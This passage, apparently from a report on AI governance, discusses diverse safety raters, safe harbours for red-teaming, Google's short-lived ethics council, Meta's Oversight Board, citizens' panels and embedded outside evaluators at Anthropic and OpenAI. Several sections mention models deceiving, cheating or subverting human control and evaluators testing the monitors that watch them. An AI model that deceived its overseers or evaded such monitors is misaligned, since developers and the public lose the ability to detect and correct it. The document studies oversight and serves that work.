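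Lora Aroyo and colleagues (2023) measured such differences directly in *DICES Dataset*. They collected conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and had a large and varied group of people judge each one, whereas most projects use only a handful of raters. One part of the study had 990 conversations and raters in the United States and India. The other had 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 Americans balanced by sex, age and ethnicity.

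Christopher Homan and colleagues then analysed more than 100,000 of these ratings in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*. They found that raters' judgements varied with combinations of characteristics, a pattern they would have partly missed by looking at one characteristic at a time. The combined effects of ethnicity and sex were especially strong among South Asian and East Asian women.

Developers often reduce many ratings to a majority verdict, so the mix of raters can decide the result. In a hypothetical case, 35% of one group and 70% of another consider a reply unsafe. If nine in ten raters come from the first group, the reply passes because only 38.5% of all raters call it unsafe, but if half come from each group, the same reply fails because 52.5% do.

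The raters in DICES judged whether a chatbot's words were unsafe and did not have to discover anything. Their ratings are mostly relevant to offensive or harmful language, where people's values are part of the judgement. To find out whether a recipe for a pathogen would work, a developer needs a virologist more than a balanced panel, because the answer doesn't depend on who reads the recipe.

### Researchers whom no company selected

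Developers can widen the search by letting people test their models without selecting the testers first. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of use discourage this. The terms forbid many of the things an attacker would do, but researchers have to do the same things to find out whether an attack works, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Midjourney had recently banned Reid Southen, a film artist, while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

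Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour). To stop criminals from claiming to be researchers, a university or other independent body could vet applicants, or companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend. Some companies already gave chosen researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues objected that a company can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support of the proposal.

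A safe harbour also has risks. Someone who finds a way to get weapons advice from a model could publish the method before the company has fixed the problem, and a large number of weak reports would take up staff time. Disclosure rules help with the first risk, but careless people may not follow them.

The results so far are limited. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting generative AI research from one part of copyright law. It found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and control of accounts, which an exemption could not change. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws and a shared way to send them to every developer affected. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise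 to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary, so a developer still decides whether outsiders may test its models, even if it no longer chooses the testers.

### A small network

Another objection is that safety experts come from a small circle of people who have worked together and think alike, as Christiano's career illustrates. He has been an employee and a director at OpenAI, a trustee at Anthropic, and an official at the agency that tests both companies' models. He also started the evaluation project that became METR, one of the outside assessors OpenAI signed up in November. Nothing suggests that he misused any of these positions. But an outsider who counts OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trust, the government and METR as four separate checks may be counting some of the same people and ideas more than once.

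Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has paid for much of the early work on AI safety. In *huw's quick takes*, a short pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, huw concedes that some close connections are inevitable because hardly anyone outside the movement cares enough about AI safety to fund it or work in it. huw still calls those connections unacceptable and wants Anthropic to try harder to find or create truly independent auditors. A reply defends METR's checks as meaningful and perhaps the best available, but admits that the conflicts of interest are immense.

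The defence is right about the present shortage. A developer that refused everyone with ties to the network might end up with reviewers who can't follow the test results, and it could mislead them more easily than it could Christiano. That is a reason to keep the insiders but a poor reason to choose only insiders, because the best individuals don't always make the best team.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws and a leading specialist would find 60 of them. A second specialist with the same training would also find 60, but 50 would be the same ones, so together they would find 70. An aviation safety engineer would find only 30, but because she looks at alarms and handovers between shifts, 20 of those would be flaws the first specialist missed. She and the first specialist would therefore find 80, more than the two specialists together. These numbers are invented, and with others the second specialist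 would add more than the engineer. A developer could learn which case is closer to the truth by recording which flaws each person finds.

Such records would also make the network less closed over time, because newcomers who find serious flaws would build the track record that outsiders now look for and cannot find. Robinson's engineers would still need months to learn how AI models behave, so OpenAI would have to start training them before it needed their judgement on a release.

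## Choosing members to represent the public

A decision-maker represents people by standing in for them when they can't take part themselves. If OpenAI added more specialists to its safety committee, the people a model might harm would still have nobody there to speak for them. Representation could make a decision acceptable to outsiders where expertise doesn't, because it addresses their complaint that they had no say.

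In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several meanings of the word that people often run together. Suppose a model could help criminals break into hospital networks, and its developer wants somebody on the safety committee to represent patients. Three of Pitkin's meanings point to different candidates:

- **Resembling the group.** A man with a chronic illness who spends weeks in hospital every year would qualify.
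- **Acting for the group.** A lawyer who has spent her career defending patients' interests would qualify, even if she has never been ill.
- **Having the group's authority.** A delegate whom patients' associations elected would qualify, and the associations could later replace him.

The chronically ill man might own shares in the developer and vote for every release, and the elected delegate might be lazy. Pitkin pointed out that resemblance concerns what representatives are like, not what they do. The experiments on all-male committees varied resemblance, so they don't show how much readers would have cared if women had elected the members.

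### When everyone is affected

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. This principle is workable when a town wants to close a road, but it is much harder to apply to decisions about a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, which could affect anybody who depends on a bank, a hospital or a power grid.

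The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what gets decided, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. If the list includes everyone any possible decision might affect, nearly everybody should vote on nearly everything. Some of the people with the most at stake aren't born yet, so they can't vote.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. This principle helps with the road, because shopkeepers there would get more say than occasional drivers. It helps less with a catastrophic risk, where stakes are similar because almost everyone could lose their life. But it counts against leaving the decision to staff and shareholders, who could gain more than other people from a release but have no more to lose.

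A few people have to represent billions, and somebody has to choose them. Google chose all the members of the advisory council on AI that it set up in 2019.

### Google's advisory council

In 2018 Google's staff had rebelled against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google withdrew from the work and published a set of AI principles. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on applying them. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

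- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician in South Africa
- De Kai, a language-technology researcher in Hong Kong
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI and its ethics
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
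- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

Google's AI council was to meet four times in 2019 and write reports. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, made clear in MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) that it could not veto a project. He also wrote that members would give their own views and not speak for their institutions, so Google wasn't claiming that anyone had authorised them.

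Google did not publish its selection criteria with the members' names. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) writes that people at the company told her they had wanted members who knew things Google didn't, came from varied backgrounds, would criticise the company bluntly, and could still listen and change their minds. No member was meant to represent a particular class of people. Google told the members late who their colleagues would be, and Bryson admits she put off looking them up.

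Critics immediately objected to two of the eight members. Gibbens's company developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, which reopened the argument over Maven. James drew much more anger because of her and her foundation's positions on gay and transgender people, immigration and climate change. Acquisti announced on 30 March that he would not take up his seat because he didn't think the council was the right forum for him to work on fairness and inclusion.

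On 1 April a group of employees published a letter demanding James's removal. By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The employees argued that AI's harms fall hardest on groups that already suffer discrimination, and that Google should put "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*). The person who took credit for choosing James had defended her as a source of "diversity of thought", which the employees called a "weaponization of the language of diversity" (letter extract in Boing Boing, 2019).

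The final count was nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders, according to Common Dreams (2019). Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The council never held its first meeting, most of which it would have spent testing Google's draft policy on face recognition.

In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) replied that the employees had mistaken disagreement for bigotry. She is a black woman who at 12 helped integrate a white school in Virginia, where other pupils stuck pins in her and pushed her down the stairs. She had taken the invitation as a sign that Google meant to treat conservatives fairly. She thought the other members would have understood her better if they could have questioned her.

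### Members, selection or power

James and the employees meant different things by representation. James belonged to groups with few members in Google's management, and she would have argued for views that many Americans hold. The employees wanted someone who would act for the people biased software would hurt, and they thought her record showed she would do the opposite. But nobody outside Google had authorised James to represent them or the employees to speak for vulnerable communities. The signatories were only about 2.5% of the roughly 100,000 people then working for Google's parent company.

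MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* includes responses from about a dozen experts, who disagreed about what had gone wrong with the council. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, blamed its membership, which included only one philosopher. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University wanted to know who at Google had chosen the members to invite, and thought an explanation of the criteria might have changed the discussion. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted the council to have the authority to reject projects.

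The choice of members best explains why the council collapsed so quickly. The employees asked Google to remove James, and the reported passages of their letter include no request for a veto. Lack of power can't explain the speed, because Axon's ethics board was also purely advisory and lasted four years.

However, Google's sole control over the selection made the dispute much worse. The employees wrote that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views", a charge they could make only because Google chose her. If outside bodies had each nominated a member, a conservative think tank might still have sent James, but Google could have answered that it hadn't chosen her. Staff might have objected anyway, but they would have been arguing with the nominating body while Google kept the council running.

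The council's lack of power probably mattered most at the end. Google gave up very little by closing a body it could ignore, and Acquisti lost no influence over any decision by leaving. This interpretation rests on one case and one comparison, and critics who already distrusted Google might have rejected any council it set up.

### How Meta fills its Oversight Board

At about the same time, Facebook (now Meta) was designing a much stronger body, the Oversight Board. The Board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta has to carry out its decisions unless that would break the law. The Board has no authority over AI releases, but Meta planned carefully how to reduce its own control over who sits on the Board.

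Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) records that the company consulted widely and agreed that it "alone should not name the entire board". The Oversight Board's charter (2023) sets out the resulting method.

| Seat | Who chooses | Who formally appoints |
|---|---|---|
| First co-chairs | Meta | Trustees |
| Other early members | Co-chairs and Meta together | Trustees |
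| Later members | A committee of the Board; Meta and the public may suggest names | Trustees |
| Trustees | Meta | Meta |

Facebook recruited four co-chairs with the help of headhunters and opened a website where anyone could nominate candidates. Facebook and the co-chairs then chose 16 more members, whom they announced in May 2020. As the first terms ended, the Oversight Board (2023) announced that Meta was withdrawing entirely from selecting members. The Board also decided to operate with 26 members rather than the 40 Facebook had originally planned.

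Members serve three-year terms and can serve at most three. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. These rules give members more protection than members of Google's council had, and more than Anthropic's trustees get from their one-year terms.

The Board tries to resemble the public mainly through geography. Each panel that hears a standard case must include someone from the region concerned. The first 20 members had lived in 27 countries and spoke at least 29 languages, but Culliford reported for Reuters that a quarter of them were from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The Board conceded at the time that it "cannot claim to represent everyone" (quoted in The Hill's *Independent Facebook oversight board announces first members*). Facebook had already made a similar point in its *Oversight Board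 Membership Selection Process* (2019) and planned to let members consult outside experts on local customs.

The Board does worse on authority. Its members' appointments trace back to co-chairs whom Facebook selected, and a committee of sitting members now chooses new ones. The public can suggest candidates but can't elect or remove members. People can judge whether the members act for Facebook's users only from the published decisions, which at least give reasons.

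Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, according to the Board. In 2024 it pledged at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, Reuters reported, less than half the yearly amount it pledged in 2024. Quartz (2026) noted that the Board's future was uncertain when the new money arrived. Because Meta can't take back money it has put in the trust, it can't punish a decision that way, but it still decides whether to contribute more.

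### What the Board's members recommend to AI companies

Several people on the Oversight Board now want AI companies to copy parts of it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend a body that makes binding decisions, publishes its reasons and draws members from around the world. They say its members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, its funding should be irrevocable, and it should control its own membership. They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative, but criticise it for working almost entirely out of public view.

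This advice draws on more than 200 Oversight Board decisions, which bound Meta, and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part. These figures measure Meta's cooperation, not whether people whose posts Meta removed think the Board treated them fairly.

Two of the recommendations are also in tension. A body that chooses its own new members is harder for a company to pack, but it may gradually become less representative. A developer could reduce this risk by reserving seats for particular regions or letting outside organisations fill some seats.

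The Board's members have a stake in whether AI companies accept outside oversight. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported in July 2026 that the Board was trying to extend its work to AI companies, and that no other company had publicly shown interest. The Board kept trying, and on 1 October it addressed an open letter to AI builders, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, drew on her experience as a member to assess what AI oversight would need.

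A larger difficulty is that the Board corrects decisions after Meta has made them. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a developer can't make criminals forget what they learned from a model in the week after its release. A similar body for AI models would have to decide before each release, on evidence about harm that hasn't happened yet.

### Drawing a panel by lot

A lottery takes the choice of members away from both the company and the sitting members. Organisers usually select a citizens' panel in two stages. They write to thousands of randomly chosen households and ask who would be willing to serve. They then draw the panel from the volunteers by stratified selection, which means choosing at random within quotas that make the panel match the population on characteristics such as age, sex, education and region.

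Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,700 people volunteered, and the organisers drew 110 members from them. One quota covered how worried people were about climate change, and an invented example shows why that was sensible. Suppose half the population is very worried about AI, and organisers write to 10,000 people. If 6% of the worried people volunteer but only 2% of the others do, there will be 300 worried volunteers and 100 others. A panel of 100 drawn without a quota would contain about 75 worried people. A quota would reduce that to 50, but each worried volunteer would then have a one-in-six chance of a seat, compared with one in two for the other volunteers.

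Quotas make the members more like the public, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), Bailey Flanigan and colleagues presented a method that meets the quotas while keeping the least likely volunteer's chance as high as possible. Quotas can't correct for differences that the organisers didn't measure. For example, people who give up their weekends may trust institutions more than people who don't.

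A lottery can select members from the whole world. For the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, organisers drew 100 locations by lottery, with better odds for more densely populated places, and local organisations recruited candidates near each one. The final 100 members came from 49 countries and reflected the world's population much more closely than the first 20 members of Meta's Oversight Board did. The governments negotiating that year's climate agreement had no duty to follow the assembly's advice.

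People chosen by lot resemble the public but lack its authority, because the public didn't elect them and can't vote them out. They also may not win more acceptance than experts. The Facebook users who rated different kinds of moderators rated juries below expert panels, often because they distrusted the other users who might serve.

### Public input on how models behave

AI developers have consulted samples of the public several times, but on how deployed models should behave. The best-known example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, its "constitution", and wanted to see what a version based on public input would contain.

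About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, used an online platform to propose rules and vote on one another's. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people.

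Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public version showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, a small but real effect. Anthropic also decided what to ask, which statements to drop and what to do with the result.

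OpenAI (2025) asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave. In 2023, Meta held a forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in these exercises had no way to say that a model was too dangerous to release.

No AI developer appears to have given a citizens' panel any say over a release or a pause, in 2025 or since. Companies have reason to prefer asking the public how a model should behave, because a new principle costs little and may improve the product, while a panel that could block a release might cost billions of dollars. Behaviour is also easier to ask about in an online survey, because participants can read a model's answer and decide whether they like it.

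### Members of the public on company boards

After OpenAI dismissed and rehired Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio called for members of the public to sit on AI companies' boards, according to the Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies*. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wanted "an inclusive set of people" who could see what was going on and act differently from regulators.

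The best part of the idea is the director's access to information. A regulator usually sees only what a company files, and a citizens' panel sees only what its organisers present, but a director can attend the meeting where executives explain why they want to release a model. Even a director who loses every vote could make it harder for other directors to ignore a risk.

Directors owe their duties to the company, so a board member chosen to represent the public may have to put the company's interests first. This conflict is smaller at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are public benefit corporations. The Corporate Governance Institute expects that other directors might find public members a nuisance before they noticed any benefit. This objection is weak, because any director who checks the executives will sometimes annoy them.

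From 1864 the US government appointed five directors to the board of the Union Pacific Railroad, which it was subsidising. They did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier fraud, in which insiders overcharged the railroad through a construction company they owned. The government's directors were a minority, and the insiders had little reason to tell them anything. To avoid the same problem, a public member of an AI developer's board would need the right to see test results.

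The selection rule matters here as much as it did at Google. If the chief executive picks the public member, the company may just be using that person's credibility. A lottery would avoid this, but one person can't be representative of the population and might be badly outmatched by six professional directors. Two or three members drawn from a larger citizens' panel could at least go back to the panel for support.

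### Whom the public trusts

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults about AI. Of these, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use it responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. Fifty-five percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked over 3,000 American adults more directly who should test AI systems for safety. Independent experts were the most popular answer, at 72%. But people who want experts to test a model don't necessarily want them to decide whether to release it.

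Both surveys also predate the attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and opinion may have changed a good deal since then. The respondents were American, so their answers don't show what people in India or Brazil think.

### Can lay people judge secret technical evidence?

The standard objection to all of these proposals is that ordinary people can't understand the evidence on a model's dangers, and that a developer can't safely show it to them. For example, a retired bus driver might not understand a report on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, and the report might help a criminal if it leaked.

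Research on juries partly answers the concern that members of the public wouldn't understand the evidence. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. The judge agreed with the jury in 78% of trials, and disagreement was no more common when the judge thought the evidence difficult. Jurors therefore don't seem to make mistakes because a case is hard. But few of those trials involved anything as technical as a model evaluation, and a judge and jury can agree on the wrong verdict.

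Jurors also hear lawyers on both sides explain the evidence and challenge each other's account of it. A safety committee's lay members might not get this help. A developer that wanted lay people to judge a release would need to pay somebody, perhaps the head of its red team, to argue against the release, and let that person question the executives in front of the panel.

Secrecy need not keep members of the public from serving on a panel. American jurors have decided espionage cases without security clearances, and a 1980 law lets the judge replace classified documents with summaries. A panel deciding about Astra would need to know how often the model broke into a hospital's network in tests, but not how it did so. Panel members could still leak information, as a developer's own employees can. The developer could keep the members' names secret until after the decision, and the Oversight Board's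 charter already allows anonymous panels.

Medical research offers a closer parallel, because lay people help approve its risks in advance. Under US federal rules, a committee that reviews experiments on human subjects must have at least one member who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The committee normally can't approve a study at a meeting unless a non-scientist is present, and researchers can't proceed without approval. But the institution chooses the members, and scientists usually outnumber the others.

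A citizens' panel would have more trouble finding time to consider a release than understanding the issues. Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends, whereas OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it had reached the Critical level. A panel might do better to leave the estimates to experts and set the limit on acceptable risk before any particular model is ready. The panel's limit, rather than one set by Christiano, Altman or OpenAI's shareholders, would then determine whether Christiano's 4% estimate of the risk of losing control of AI counted for or against a release. The panel would still depend on whoever wrote its briefing, so the developer shouldn't be the only one to write it.

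## Outside evaluators chosen by the developer

A citizens' panel would need somebody to examine the model and explain the results to the panel. So far, developers have picked the outsiders who do this work. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought in several organisations as embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal models, records or staff. None appears to have the power to stop a release. Most can publish a judgement, but it will change little unless people believe it. Nobody seems to have measured whether staff or the public believe these judgements, so the case for and against these arrangements rests on their terms, a few published findings, and argument.

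### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have worried about independence for much longer than AI researchers have. Under their international code of ethics, an auditor is independent in fact if nothing improper influences her judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, well-informed outsider would see no reason to think that something does. An auditor who checks her brother's company can't appear independent, even if she is scrupulously honest. An auditor with no visible ties to a company may appear independent while a secret hope of working there influences her judgement.

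Independence in fact is a state of mind, so outsiders have to infer it from circumstances they can check. For an evaluator at an AI developer, seven questions cover most of them:

- Who picks the organisation? A developer can choose one whose methods rarely find anything.
- Who approves its individual staff? The developer may be able to keep out the most awkward member of the team.
- Who pays? An evaluator that lives on a developer's fees has a reason not to offend it.
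- Who sets the scope? The likeliest place for a problem may lie outside it.
- Whom may the evaluator interview? Employees often know things that the records leave out.
- Who controls publication? People can't take account of a finding they never see.
- Who can end the contract? A developer that can end it at will can do so when the findings look bad.

An evaluator can do well on most of these questions and still mislead people, through no fault of its own, if the developer limits what it can examine. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden problem, and that an honest, unpaid evaluator under no pressure finds 90% of the problems in whatever it examines. With access to everything, it finds 180 and misses 20, so 2.4% of the 820 models with clean reports have a problem. If the developer shows it only the part of the work that contains half the problems, it finds 90 and misses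 110, so 12.1% of the 910 models with clean reports have a problem.

### From private tests to "employee-like access"

Outside testing of AI models began on much weaker terms. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had never audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that they would affect a release.

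Testing expanded over the next few years. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders assess the model's ability to hack, deceive, and work alone for long periods. But outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

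On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed the idea but said a handful of entities shouldn't control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

The developers' pledges were more generous than the terms they had sought in negotiations. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that both developers had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

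### Anthropic's three evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share even architectural information when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

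METR can publish its view of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. The six people on METR's team work under binding agreements, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents those colleagues from checking the team's conclusions.

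SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has far fewer rights than METR. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic places its evaluators in three tiers, with SecureBio in the first and METR in the third. Evaluators in the second tier will get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review, so it will decide whether to promote SecureBio after reading SecureBio's assessment of its work.

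The consulting company Accenture agreed on 18 September to evaluate and attack Anthropic's models through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that in the long term such funding should come from pooled or government sources.

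Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, including a joint group, announced in December 2025, to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Such ties are a well-known risk in financial auditing. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen a second reason not to upset a client whose accounts were fraudulent. A finding that frightened customers away from Claude would cost Accenture money too, though nothing suggests that Accenture will be lenient with Anthropic.

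The table applies the seven questions to the three arrangements. "Open" means that no term appears to be public.

| Question | METR | SecureBio | Accenture (Faculty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the organisation? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who approves individual staff? | Open | Open | Open |
| Who pays? | METR | Open | Anthropic |
| Who sets the scope? | Open; covers risks, incidents and practices | Open; covers one chapter of a risk report | Open; covers evaluation and red-teaming |
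| Whom may it interview? | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Open | Open |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic must approve | Open; rights more limited than METR's |
| Who can end the contract? | Open | Open | Open |

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, but the teams also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly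 the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since six people may find important things and still leave most of the company unexamined.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them "deep access", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. The four agreements differ a good deal.

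Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for them to examine: whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anybody could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering.

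OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Formal conversations have to go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), and the team works on OpenAI's computers.

Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Readers have to take Apollo's word for any conclusion whose evidence is redacted, so heavier redaction makes Apollo's independence more important.

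Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule is reasonable because an engineer's passing remark may be wrong, but OpenAI will presumably be slowest to confirm the most damaging remarks. Apollo's main protection is that it can reveal when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

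METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, and METR decides what to look for within it. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. In a footnote to its announcement, quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

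Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the clearest terms for an outside evaluation in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, it will judge whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating by models. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and supplies equipment and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and will publish which requests succeeded.

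Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, the public would learn nothing from an assessment of a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI holds it back. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would still see the results, because it receives the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

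Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff debug and improve them, and will publish some of what they learn. If Goodfire later judged a model it had helped to fix, it would partly be judging its own work, which is a threat to independence under the accountants' code. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but its owners now know what OpenAI might pay.

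| Question | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the organisation? | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who approves individual staff? | Open | Open | OpenAI | Open |
| Who pays? | Open | METR, which accepts no compensation for evaluations | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Open |
| Who sets the scope? | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI fixes the run; METR sets priorities within it | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on extra access | Open |
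| Whom may it interview? | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Open | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Open |
| Who controls publication? | Apollo, subject to redactions and confirmation of staff statements | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Goodfire, subject to redactions |
| Who can end the contract? | Open | Open | Open | Open |

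The last row is empty for every evaluator at both companies. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows why this matters. METR assessed several companies' internal models for it, and a participant could withdraw without METR disclosing it. If evaluators completed 100 assessments and found serious problems in 40, companies could quietly withdraw from 20 of those 40. The public would then see 80 reports, 75% of them clean, when the true figure was 60%. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their evaluators before the work was finished, so people would at least notice a missing report.

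### The complaints, and OpenAI's reply

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise".

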